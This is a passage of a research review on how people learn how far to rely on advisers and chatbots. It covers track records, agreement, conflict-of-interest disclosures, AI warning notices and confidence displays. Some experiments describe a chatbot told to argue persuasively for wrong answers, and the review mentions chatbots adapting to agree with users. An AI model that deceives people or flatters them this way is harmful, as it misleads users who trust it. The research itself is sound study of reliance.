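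The 67% shows how a good record can mislead. These students gave up a correct answer that they had been almost certain of because an adviser that had been right four times told them to. They had some reason to do so, since the feedback had just shown them that two of their other confident answers were wrong. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

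Conversations swayed people more than hints did (42% against 17% overall), but an adviser's record affected its influence in both cases. Jones and colleagues think students may simply have learned whether the adviser's answers tended to be right, as they would with a gauge, and that conversation also made the advice more persuasive.

Conversation also helped students spot false claims, at least on subjects they felt sure about. In conversations without feedback on the first four questions, students who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Jones and colleagues pooled all four experiments and estimated that a chatbot arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% confident in their own answer, and about 1 point with people who were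 50% confident. People mostly ask about things they are unsure of, where this protection is weakest.

Oddly, students resisted the always-wrong adviser's false claims but then relied on it as much as ever. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The experiment's design is another possible explanation. The first four questions were two that the student had confidently got right and two that the student had confidently got wrong, so the always-right and always-wrong advisers each agreed with two of the student's answers and disputed two. Without feedback, a student could tell the advisers apart only by the quality of their arguments.

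### Human advisers, and why an adviser is wrong

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, who was told to argue for a given answer. The advisers were right on either all or half of the first four questions, and everyone received feedback. Across all five questions, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. On the fifth question, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 55% of the time if it had been right on half of the earlier questions and 90% if it had been right on all of them. The human advisers' record made no detectable difference (45% and 51%).

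People who dealt with a human adviser noticed how often the adviser was right but did not become more willing to rely on them. One likely reason is that the human advisers could not explain their correct answers well. They often had to argue for an answer they had not chosen, and even when their side was right, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot.

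On the first question, before it had any track record, the chatbot persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. A perfect record raised the chatbot's figure only to 90%. That change could be chance, although an exploratory comparison that accounted for whether its answers were true did find a rise. Jones and colleagues conclude that people rely heavily on a chatbot from the start and do so less only when they see it fail. Algorithm aversion is an extreme version of this pattern.

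People were poor at telling why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, students who had the always-wrong adviser thought it about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). The difference matters for future use because an adviser that makes honest mistakes may be reliable on another subject, while one that is working against you will be wrong wherever that serves its purpose.

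These experiments probably overstate how far an ordinary chatbot can mislead people. The researchers told the chatbot to defend wrong answers, whereas Pritchard notes that chatbots usually retract a made-up claim as soon as a user objects. The students earned nothing for being right, and they had only five short conversations with the adviser, all in one sitting. On the other hand, they got better feedback than people usually do. Financial or dietary advice can take months to prove right or wrong, and by then other things have affected the outcome.

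### Judging a source by how often it agrees with you

People who get no feedback can still judge a source by comparing its answers with their own. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) propose that people give more weight to agreement and disagreement on questions where they feel sure. If an adviser disputes your answer, you should think less of the adviser if you were certain, but only slightly less if you were guessing.

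Judging advisers by how often they agree with you works if your mistakes are independent of theirs. Suppose you are right 70% of the time on two-choice questions. An adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with you on 62% of them (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. That difference is hard to notice. But if you count only the answers you are 95% sure of, and you are right on 95% of those, the better adviser will agree with you 77% of the time and the other 59%.

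Pescetelli and Yeung asked 46 people to judge, 500 times each, which of two briefly flashed boxes contained more dots. After most judgments, one of four virtual advisers gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others got no feedback on individual answers, but the more accurate advisers still influenced them more.

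A second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. In every ten questions, participants got about seven right and three wrong. On average, two advisers each disputed 1.5 of the right answers, but one disputed 2.5 of the wrong answers and the other only 0.5. As a result, the first was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, while the second was right 60% of the time and agreed 80% of the time.

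Participants without feedback rated advisers as more competent the more often the advisers agreed with them, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Accuracy had some effect on how far an adviser moved people's answers, but agreement had a larger one. Even participants with feedback gave advisers some credit for agreeing with them.

How often a source agrees with you is a useful clue to its accuracy if the source is independent, but it is misleading if the source shares your mistakes. A chatbot's agreement is likely to be misleading, because chatbots learn from text that contains popular misconceptions their users also hold. They may also adapt to the user, as the chatbot did in Maier and colleagues' donation study. Someone who judges such a chatbot by how often it agrees with them will come to think it more accurate than it is.

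Pescetelli and Yeung's results also help explain why Jones and colleagues' students learned so little without feedback. Both advisers agreed with the students equally often, and the students' own confidence was a poor guide to the truth, so agreement could not help them.

The form of an answer also affects how easily people can spot a bad source. A wrong number can be absurd enough to reveal that the source is unreliable, such as 1450 as the date of the American constitution, but a wrong answer to a two-choice question is still one of the two options that seemed possible. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments, people who estimated the dates of historical events could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback.

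### Learning the subject from the source

A source's advice on one question can also change people's own estimates on later questions. If you ask how far London is from Rome, the answer may improve your next guess about the distance from Paris to Madrid. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, tested this in three experiments by measuring the estimates people gave before seeing any advice on each question.

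In the first experiment, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. They answered ten questions alone. On the next twenty, one group saw the estimates of a single earlier participant, another saw an estimate from a different person each time, and a third saw no advice. Nobody learned the true distances or how good the advisers were.

Students without advice did not improve. Their first estimates were off by 65% on average at the start and 70% later. The average error fell from 60% to 49% among students with a single adviser and from 66% to 46% among those with changing advisers. The students who started out worst improved most.

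The students could also revise each estimate after seeing the advice, which is what judge-advisor experiments normally study. Revising reduced the average error by only about 5 more points. By the end, the advised groups were 28 points more accurate than the group without advice, and Schultze and colleagues attribute 83% of that advantage to learning. Part of the advantage arose because the group without advice got slightly worse. Learning accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement when the advised students are compared with their own earlier performance.

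The *weight of advice* misses all of this learning because it starts from the estimate a person gives just before seeing the advice. If earlier advice has already shifted that estimate, the person has less distance left to move and seems to be ignoring a source that has influenced them a great deal. Schultze and colleagues suggest that this may account for some of the egocentric discounting in earlier studies.

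### Frames of reference

Schultze and colleagues think the advice gave students a frame of reference, a sense of the right scale for a type of question. Someone who knows that Germany is roughly 900 km from north to south won't guess that two German cities are 2,000 km apart. Students who noticed that their own estimates were usually higher than the adviser's could lower their later estimates, even for cities that had not come up before.

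Further analysis supports this account. The students improved mostly at judging the general scale of the quantities, and hardly at all at judging their order, such as which of two distances is longer.

This is the best experimental model of using a source to get oriented, which many of CNTI's interviewees gave as a reason for asking chatbots. It also shows how *directional trust* can help over time. Students learned that their guesses ran too high, and this did not depend on any particular piece of advice being accurate.

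The second experiment shows how flawed a source can be and still help. Schultze and colleagues asked 132 students to estimate the weight of objects such as a hammer and an umbrella by looking at them. They chose the best, the middle and the worst of 61 earlier participants as advisers, and told students where their adviser had ranked. The average errors were:

| Adviser | Adviser's error | Students' first estimates | Students' final estimates |
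|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 199% | 201% |
| Worst of 61 | 523% | 235% | 248% |
| Middle of 61 | 150% | 120% | 115% |
| Best of 61 | 33% | 84% | 62% |

An underestimate can't be off by more than 100%, so errors this large come mainly from guesses that are far too heavy. The middle adviser's guesses were poor, but students who saw them made much better first estimates than students who saw no advice. These students ended up more accurate than the adviser, perhaps because they combined the adviser's sense of scale with their own idea of which objects were heavier.

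Students with the worst adviser made first estimates that were 37 points worse than those of students without advice. This difference could be due to chance, but with only about 33 students in each group and guesses that varied widely, the experiment could easily have missed real harm.

In the third experiment, 160 students again estimated distances, with advice from either the best or the worst of 76 earlier participants. Half learned their adviser's rank. Students with the best adviser cut their average error from 68% to 32% if they knew the rank and from 56% to 37% if they did not. These gains were not detectably different. The worst adviser's estimates were off by 146% on average, and students who saw them neither improved nor got detectably worse, whether or not they knew the rank.

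Students apparently recognised the worst adviser as bad and did not adopt that adviser's sense of scale, but they underestimated the size of that adviser's errors. Those who had not learned that adviser's rank thought the advice was off by 49% on average, a third of the true figure. In the second experiment, students guessed an error of 134% for the adviser whose real error was 523%.

The type of error should matter as much as its size. Suppose a chatbot's estimates of building costs scatter by 40%, evenly around the true figures. One estimate tells you little, but with 16 independent ones you can judge how far your own guesses tend to be too high or too low, to within about 10% (40% ÷ √16). If the chatbot always understates costs by 20%, you will learn to understate them too, and asking more often will only make you more confident. A modest bias is also harder to notice than the wild guesses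 of the worst advisers studied by Schultze and colleagues.

Each experiment took place in one session, so the results don't show how long such learning lasts. The experiments also covered only distances and weights, where a single correction of scale improves every later answer. A user learning about a legal system or a medical condition from a chatbot has no such scale to correct. Schultze and colleagues warn that people who know very little about a difficult subject may fail to recognise bad advice and learn the wrong lesson from it.

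### Learning from a chatbot or from a web search

In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad describes seven experiments that she and Jin Ho Yun ran with more than 10,000 people. They compared what people know after asking a chatbot with what they know after searching the web. In most of the experiments, participants used either a chatbot or ordinary Google results to research a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, for as long as they liked. They then wrote advice on the topic for a friend.

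People who had used a chatbot wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. Readers who did not know which tool the writer had used found this advice less helpful and were less likely to adopt it. The difference remained when the researchers gave both groups the same facts, and when they compared ordinary Google results with Google's own AI summaries. Melumad attributes the difference to people learning more when they have to find, interpret and combine information themselves.

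The chatbot users said they had put less effort into writing their advice, though, so they may have known more than they wrote down.

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, found no clear difference in how much people learned from a chatbot and from a search engine. They had 194 people use one or the other to research a familiar controversy, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research. Chatbot users added 2.77 new arguments on average and search users 2.58, a difference that could be chance. The two groups also justified their opinions about equally well. The study was too small to detect a modest advantage for either tool.

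The two sets of results may be compatible. Most people already know the main arguments about school uniforms, so they had little to learn from either tool, whereas a beginner can learn a lot about growing vegetables. Chatbot users in Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's study also spent about eight minutes on the task, while search users spent five and a half, so chatbot users may have needed more time to learn the same amount.

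In education the evidence is more favourable to chatbots. According to *The calculator analogy*, four large meta-analyses published in 2025 linked the use of language models to moderate or large gains in students' achievement, though the pooled studies used very different methods. People are poor judges of how much they have learned. In an experiment described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more mentally engaged than students who used traditional study methods, but scored lower on a test afterwards.

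Melumad and Yun also gave people a chatbot that supplied live web links with its summaries. Participants had little motivation to open the links once they had read the summary, and they still learned less than people who used ordinary search.

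## Do warnings about a source reduce reliance on it?

Warnings about a source often lower people's trust in it, but their effect on reliance is weaker and less consistent, and in one setting they increase it. Doctors may have to disclose that a drug company pays them, for example, and chatbots carry a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. Such warnings seem sensible because people who get no feedback on a source's answers learn little about how far to rely on it.

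### When an adviser admits to a motive

An adviser has a *conflict of interest* when they stand to gain from giving you bad advice. Regulators often require the adviser to disclose it, on the theory that you will then discount the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this theory with jars of coins, and Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the full results.

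The 147 participants were students, divided into estimators and advisers. The six jars were worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine it closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate and nothing if they missed by more than $5.

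Some advisers were paid on the same scale as the estimators, so they earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more the further the estimate rose above the true value, up to $5.50. For some of these conflicted advisers, the researchers printed a bold note under the advice, telling the estimator that a higher estimate would earn the adviser more. All advisers also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. Comparing this estimate with their advice shows how far they knowingly exaggerated. The true average value was $18.16.

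| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

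Disclosure roughly doubled how much advisers exaggerated, from $3.32 above their private estimates to $7.10. Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may inflate it to compensate (strategic exaggeration). They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing).

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarises later experiments that support moral licensing more clearly. Participants judged biased advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. The evidence on strategic exaggeration was mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down, apparently because they feared that obvious exaggeration would put listeners off.

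Estimators discounted advice that came with a disclosed conflict of interest, but not by enough. That advice was $7.68 higher than advice from advisers who gained from accuracy, and estimators subtracted only $3.75 more from it, about half the difference. From the note, they knew the direction of the bias but not its size, and researchers' warnings about anchors had failed for the same reason. To work out the size, estimators would have had to guess how tempting the adviser found the money and how honest the adviser was.

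The coin-jar results make the case against disclosure look slightly stronger than it is. Students tend to undervalue a jar of coins, so the inflated advice happened to bring the average estimate almost exactly to the true value. Even so, individual estimates were less accurate and estimators earned less, though the drop in earnings was only borderline significant (p = .052).

A second experiment avoided this problem by having 261 people estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and the advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers who were rewarded for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average, compared with $236,000 from those with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 from those who had disclosed one. The houses had sold for an average of $190,000. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly this time, which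 tended to make them more accurate, but they still earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict, because the advisers' extra exaggeration outweighed the benefit of discounting.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that it works best in laboratory studies that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A second opinion can also help, but Loewenstein and colleagues report that people weighed two pieces of advice properly only when they received both at once, knew which adviser had a conflict of interest, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased.

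Competition among advisers may work better than a disclosure notice. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

### Trusting less and complying more

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) had advisers and recipients meet in person and found that disclosure could make bad advice harder to refuse. Estimators in the coin and house experiments never had to refuse an adviser in person.

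In six experiments, 1,170 people took part in pairs. One person, the chooser, picked one of two dice to roll for prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. Die A had clearly better prizes, and more than nine in ten people preferred it in pilot tests. In most of the experiments, the chooser could see every prize. The other person, the adviser, recommended a die and usually got a reward only if the chooser picked die B. Most advisers therefore recommended die B. The table shows how many of the choosers who were advised to pick die B did so.

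| Experiment | Conflict not disclosed | Adviser disclosed it | Third party disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 53% | 81% | – |
| 2. Larger prizes | 36% | 82% | – |
| 3. Third-party disclosure | – | 84% | 52% |
| 4. Adviser aware of third-party disclosure | – | 92% | 72% |
| 4. Adviser unaware of it | – | 92% | 47% |
| 5. Choice in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% | – |
| 5. Choice in private | 15% | 59% | – |
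| 6. Adviser knows about a hidden prize | 64% | 87% | – |

In the first experiment, disclosure lowered choosers' agreement that the adviser had put their interests first from 3.35 to 2.86 out of 5, but it raised compliance from 53% to 81%. Choosers felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort at the thought of refusing.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can put pressure on people to follow the advice. Sah and colleagues describe one source of this pressure, the panhandler effect. An adviser who reveals that they gain if you choose B has in effect asked you for a favour, and refusing in person is awkward. Loewenstein and colleagues describe another, insinuation anxiety. A patient who turns down a drug trial after learning that the doctor gets a fee may worry that the refusal looks like an accusation of corruption.

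Kindness is a weaker explanation. Choosers in the first experiment liked the disclosing advisers slightly less and were less pleased with their own choices. A kind chooser would help the adviser no matter who revealed the conflict, but compliance fell from 84% to 52% when the chooser learned of it from the written instructions instead of from the adviser. It fell further when the adviser didn't know that the chooser knew. Choosers also complied less when they had time away from the adviser. In the fifth experiment, 88% picked die B in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict, but the figure fell to 50% when they could reconsider in private.

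Each comparison involved only a few dozen choosers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the main effect appeared every time the researchers compared an adviser's disclosure with silence.

Even third-party disclosure, the best form, didn't clearly protect people. In the third experiment, 52% of those who received it followed the bad advice, compared with 53% of those who received no disclosure in the first. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments and die B was slightly more attractive in the first. Still, it suggests that third-party disclosure removed the social pressure without making people much less likely to take the advice.

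### What could carry over to a machine

The pressure in these experiments came from a person who would lose a reward and might know why. Most people who ask a chatbot don't face that pressure, because they ask in private and can ignore the answer without offending anyone. If a chatbot revealed that its owner earns a commission on a hotel it had recommended, most users could easily turn the hotel down.

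Some pressure to comply might remain. In the fifth die experiment, disclosure raised compliance from 15% to 59% even when choosers decided alone, perhaps because the adviser would still lose a voucher. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend, or who wants its maker to do well, might feel a little of the same reluctance to reject its advice.

Insufficient discounting seems much more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on the adviser's feelings. A user who learns about the hotel commission knows which way the recommendation is biased, but not whether the commission moved the hotel to first place from second or from fortieth.

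Loewenstein and colleagues point out that a disclosure can also raise trust if people take it as a sign of honesty. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found some signs of this with AI. Some of the 52 people surveyed took a notice about possible inaccuracy as evidence that the system knew its limits, and one said it increased their confidence.

Although a chatbot feels no guilt, the people who build and sell it do, and warning everybody about its mistakes may relieve that guilt and make them feel freer to release it. Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* quotes a related remark from the coin-jar paper, that disclosure can reduce legal liability and "forestall more substantial institutional change". Strategic exaggeration could also arise unintentionally if a company refined its chatbot by keeping the answers that users followed despite the notice, since those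 might be the most assertive ones. Both possibilities are conjectures, since the experiments tested only human advisers.

### "AI can make mistakes"

The notice on most chatbots doesn't mention a motive. It is closer to the boilerplate in financial documents, which Cain and Don Moore imitated in an unpublished experiment. They asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after showing them a number that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the number came from someone trying to push their answers in a stated direction, and others that it was random or that its source may have been trying to push them "one way or another". The numbers strongly influenced the answers, and the type of warning made no detectable difference.

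Fuller warnings about AI change people's attitudes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* describes a preregistered experiment from 2026 in which Jiawei Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. Everyone watched the same five conversations between a user and a chatbot, about diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. The only warning the 116 people in the baseline group saw was the standard notice at the bottom of the chat window.

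The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk, giving an example of a bad answer about health, and explaining what was wrong with it. Some groups saw risks from a general list, and others from a list specific to health. Some groups also read cards about how language models produce such errors.

People who read the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 in the baseline group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining how the errors arise made no clear difference (p = .071).

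The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Their confidence rating was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. People's written comments suggest why. Many concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Some decided that the warnings applied to other people, and one, who wrote "I pay $20 a month for Chat GPT", attributed the bad examples to a worse product than their own.

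The cards' effects varied by person and task. In the baseline group, people who knew the least about language models trusted them the most and felt the most confident about when to use them. The cards narrowed these differences in trust and confidence. Among people who had read the cards, only those who already understood the technology became more confident about when to rely on it, and people who dislike effortful thinking became less confident. These comparisons were exploratory, and the knowledge test had only two questions.

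The cards also made people less comfortable using a chatbot instead of a web search for medical questions and for help with a disability or condition. They had no detectable effect on a chatbot's appeal as company for someone lonely.

Zhou and colleagues measured people's attitudes but not their reliance. Participants never had to accept or reject an answer, so the study can't show whether lower trust led to better decisions. Confidence in deciding when to rely on a source is also a doubtful goal, because someone can be confident and wrong. People who have just rated the importance of a series of risks may report less trust because that seems to be the expected response. Every group saw some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show whether the standard notice has any effect.

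*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a short notice with no notice and measured what people did. The researchers asked 400 online workers to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. People answered, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made the advice good about as often as bad. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

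On the logic questions, people who saw the notice followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often than people who did not, but the notice did not detectably raise the share of questions they got right. Highlighting uncertain words and withholding the final answer, which were more elaborate interventions, mostly reduced reliance on both good and bad advice. On the jars, the notice made people move less toward the advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

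Tests of medical answers have given weaker results. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. People were sometimes, but not always, more willing to get a second opinion when an answer had a disclaimer. The researchers did not vary the disclaimers independently of the other features, so the differences may have other causes. The content of the answers mattered much more, with trust about 2 points lower on a 7-point scale for inaccurate answers, although no clinician had checked which answers were accurate.

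Todkar's survey covered finance, medicine and AI, and varied where the disclaimer appeared on the page or left it out. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. They rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when the page had no disclaimer, and at 3.40 when it had a bold one, so people's own accounts are weak evidence of a warning's influence.

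### The limit of a uniform warning

A notice that appears under every answer cannot help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes your confidence in a claim only if its probability depends on whether the claim is true, and a permanent notice appears either way.

A fixed notice can only correct people's opinion of the source as a whole, and many people don't need that correction. Most of the adults in Quinnipiac's poll already doubted information from AI, so they learn nothing new from the notice and can reasonably ignore it. Bo and colleagues expect the notice's effect to fade as people get used to it, a problem known as alarm fatigue, though their participants saw it only four times.

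Suppose the notice persuades someone that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, when they had assumed 95%. They ask it 100 yes-or-no questions, of which they would get 60 right by themselves. If they follow every answer, they get 80 right. The notice has made their opinion of the chatbot more accurate, but their best policy is still to follow it every time, including the 20 times it is wrong.

The correction is more useful when mistakes are serious. If a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good, an answer is worth acting on only if it is at least 90% likely to be right, so the same person should stop acting on the chatbot's unchecked answers to such questions. A general warning can therefore help people decide which kinds of question to bring to a chatbot, even though it can't help them judge a particular reply.

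A warning can also help with numerical estimates, where it makes sense to give all of a source's estimates less weight if the source is worse than you thought. In the earlier distance example, someone who learns that a friend's guesses typically miss by 200 km rather than 100 km should cut the friend's weight from 50% to 20%.

People can also respond to a general warning by checking the advice, which may explain why the same notice under every answer improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions. The notice could not show which advice was wrong, but it may have prompted people to check the chatbot's reasoning against the question, and sometimes they could find the flaw. People have much less to check when they are judging a photograph of a jar of beans. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it, and one improvement among several comparisons could also be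 luck.

Checking every answer takes a long time, though. If each check takes two minutes, someone who checks all 100 answers spends more than three hours finding 20 mistakes. Doubting every answer equally may also explain why most people in Yazan and colleagues' study checked either all six answers or none.

A warning about a particular weakness helps people decide what to check first. In the earlier example of 100 claims with five mistakes, all among the ten references, a general notice leaves the reader thinking that each claim has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong. A warning that half the references are wrong would direct them to the ten claims worth checking. Zhou and colleagues make a similar case for health-specific warnings. They argue that nobody can reliably estimate how often a chatbot's answers lead to harm, but designers can still show people where harm is likely.

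Chatbots also add their own disclaimers, such as a reminder that they are not doctors, to some answers and not others. These could help if they appeared more often on dangerous answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested whether they do, using ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often the answers to a case included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

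## Does showing how sure an answer is help people use it?

Unlike a permanent notice, a confidence signal that changes from one answer to the next might help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot could put a percentage beside each reply, shade the doubtful words, or begin some answers with "I'm not sure, but". Weather forecasters have long done something similar when they give a 30% chance of rain. Most people know forecasts are sometimes wrong and still use them, so forecasts are a good first test of whether such signals help.

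### Weather forecasts

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) examines what a stated probability adds to a forecast. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiments at length.

Students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 simulated winter days, they saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Salting is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17%. Students who finished with enough play money received some real cash.

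In the first experiment, 304 students saw one of four kinds of forecast. Some got only a temperature. Others also got the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. The rest got the temperature and a recommendation from a computer that applied the 17% rule. The forecasts were off by about 3°F on average on half of the days and by about 6.5°F on the other half.

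The table shows how far students' choices fell short of the best possible ones, in play dollars per day. LeClerc calculated the shortfall from the odds, so luck does not affect it. The figures cover only the students who saw the more accurate forecasts first, roughly half of them.

| Forecast | Shortfall, small errors | Shortfall, large errors | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
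| Temperature and recommendation | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Both ways of giving the odds improved decisions and trust compared with a bare temperature. The recommendation made no detectable difference to either.

The odds also changed how students reacted to bad forecasts. On days when salting was the right choice at both levels of error, students without odds salted less often when the errors doubled (58% of the time, down from 63%), while students with odds salted more often (72%, up from 64%). LeClerc's explanation is that a forecast of 35°F looks plainly wrong when the temperature drops to 29°F, whereas one that includes a 20% chance of freezing allows for it. Students given the odds trusted the forecasts more, but their trust fell about as much as other students' when the errors doubled,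 with no detectable difference.

The odds did not help the other half of the students, who saw the bad forecasts first. These students also trusted the better forecasts less (2.4) than students who had started with the better ones (2.9). Stating its uncertainty may not help a source regain trust after a bad start.

Stated odds can also mislead people when a small chance calls for action. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who knew the odds salted less often than students who did not. The few who described a rule of thumb based on the percentage said they salted from about 31%, nearly twice the correct threshold. They seem to have read "20%" as "it probably won't freeze". That was true, but salting was still the better choice because failing to salt before a freeze cost six times as much as salting.

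This experiment favoured stated odds because the odds were accurate (LeClerc generated the night temperatures to match them) and students always had a safe option at a known price. Someone reading a chatbot's answer may have neither advantage.

### How fewer mistakes can leave decisions no better

Studies of AI often report that a confidence display "reduced overreliance", but a display can do that without helping anyone. To see whether it helped, we need to know how often people followed wrong answers, how often they followed right ones, and how often their final answers were right.

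Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The numbers below are invented.

| | No display | Display that makes people warier | Display that marks errors well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 72 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Final answers correct (of 100) | 76 | 76 | 84 |

The display in the middle column halves overreliance but does not make people more accurate. It helps them distinguish right answers from wrong ones, leading them to reject an additional 40% of the wrong answers but only an additional 10% of the right ones. Because there are four times as many right answers, the right answers they lose cancel out the wrong answers they avoid.

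In general, if the chatbot is right with probability *p*, the change in final accuracy on yes-or-no questions is

(1 − p) × fall in following wrong answers − p × fall in following right answers

The more accurate a chatbot is, the more it matters if a confidence display discourages people from relying on its right answers. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, a display that lowers reliance on right answers by one percentage point has to lower reliance on wrong answers by 19 points to make up for it.

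A display that makes people generally more cautious can be worth having even if they are right no more often, when following a wrong answer costs much more than rejecting a right one. If the first mistake costs $10 and the second costs $1, people lose $168 without a display and $96 with the one that makes them warier.

### What chatbots' wording leaves out

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a chatbot's accuracy from its ordinary prose. Each of 301 participants read 40 answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all since replaced, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some questions were multiple-choice, at levels from high school to professional exams, and others were trivia. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the probability that the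 model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

Given one right answer and one wrong answer drawn at random, the model's own probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities had a good deal of *discrimination*, or ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, but most of it was lost in the prose.

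In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of three different lengths, saying in each that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People were more confident in an answer when the wording was surer. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, with "not sure" for low values and "sure" for high ones. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, because no participant used a chatbot whose wording matched its probability throughout. Someone who did might learn to pay more attention to the wording, or might stop noticing it.

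Final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Participants mostly knew too little to do better than the models. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if your own answer is worse. It would have been more useful if participants could have looked the question up or declined to answer, just as students in the salting game could always choose to buy salt.

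Sunnie Kim, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a 2024 experiment in which people sought medical information from an AI search engine that expressed doubt in different ways. Do and Geyer (2025) report in *Hide or Highlight* that the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance in this experiment and improved people's judgments about the correct answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) report in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that an impersonal version ("there is an uncertainty, but...") worked less well.

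The number of options may explain why final answers improved in one study and not in the other. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one, while rejecting a wrong answer to one of Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice questions leaves three options. An open question to a chatbot has even more possible answers, so results from yes-or-no questions probably overstate how much a phrase like this can help.

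### Scores and shaded words

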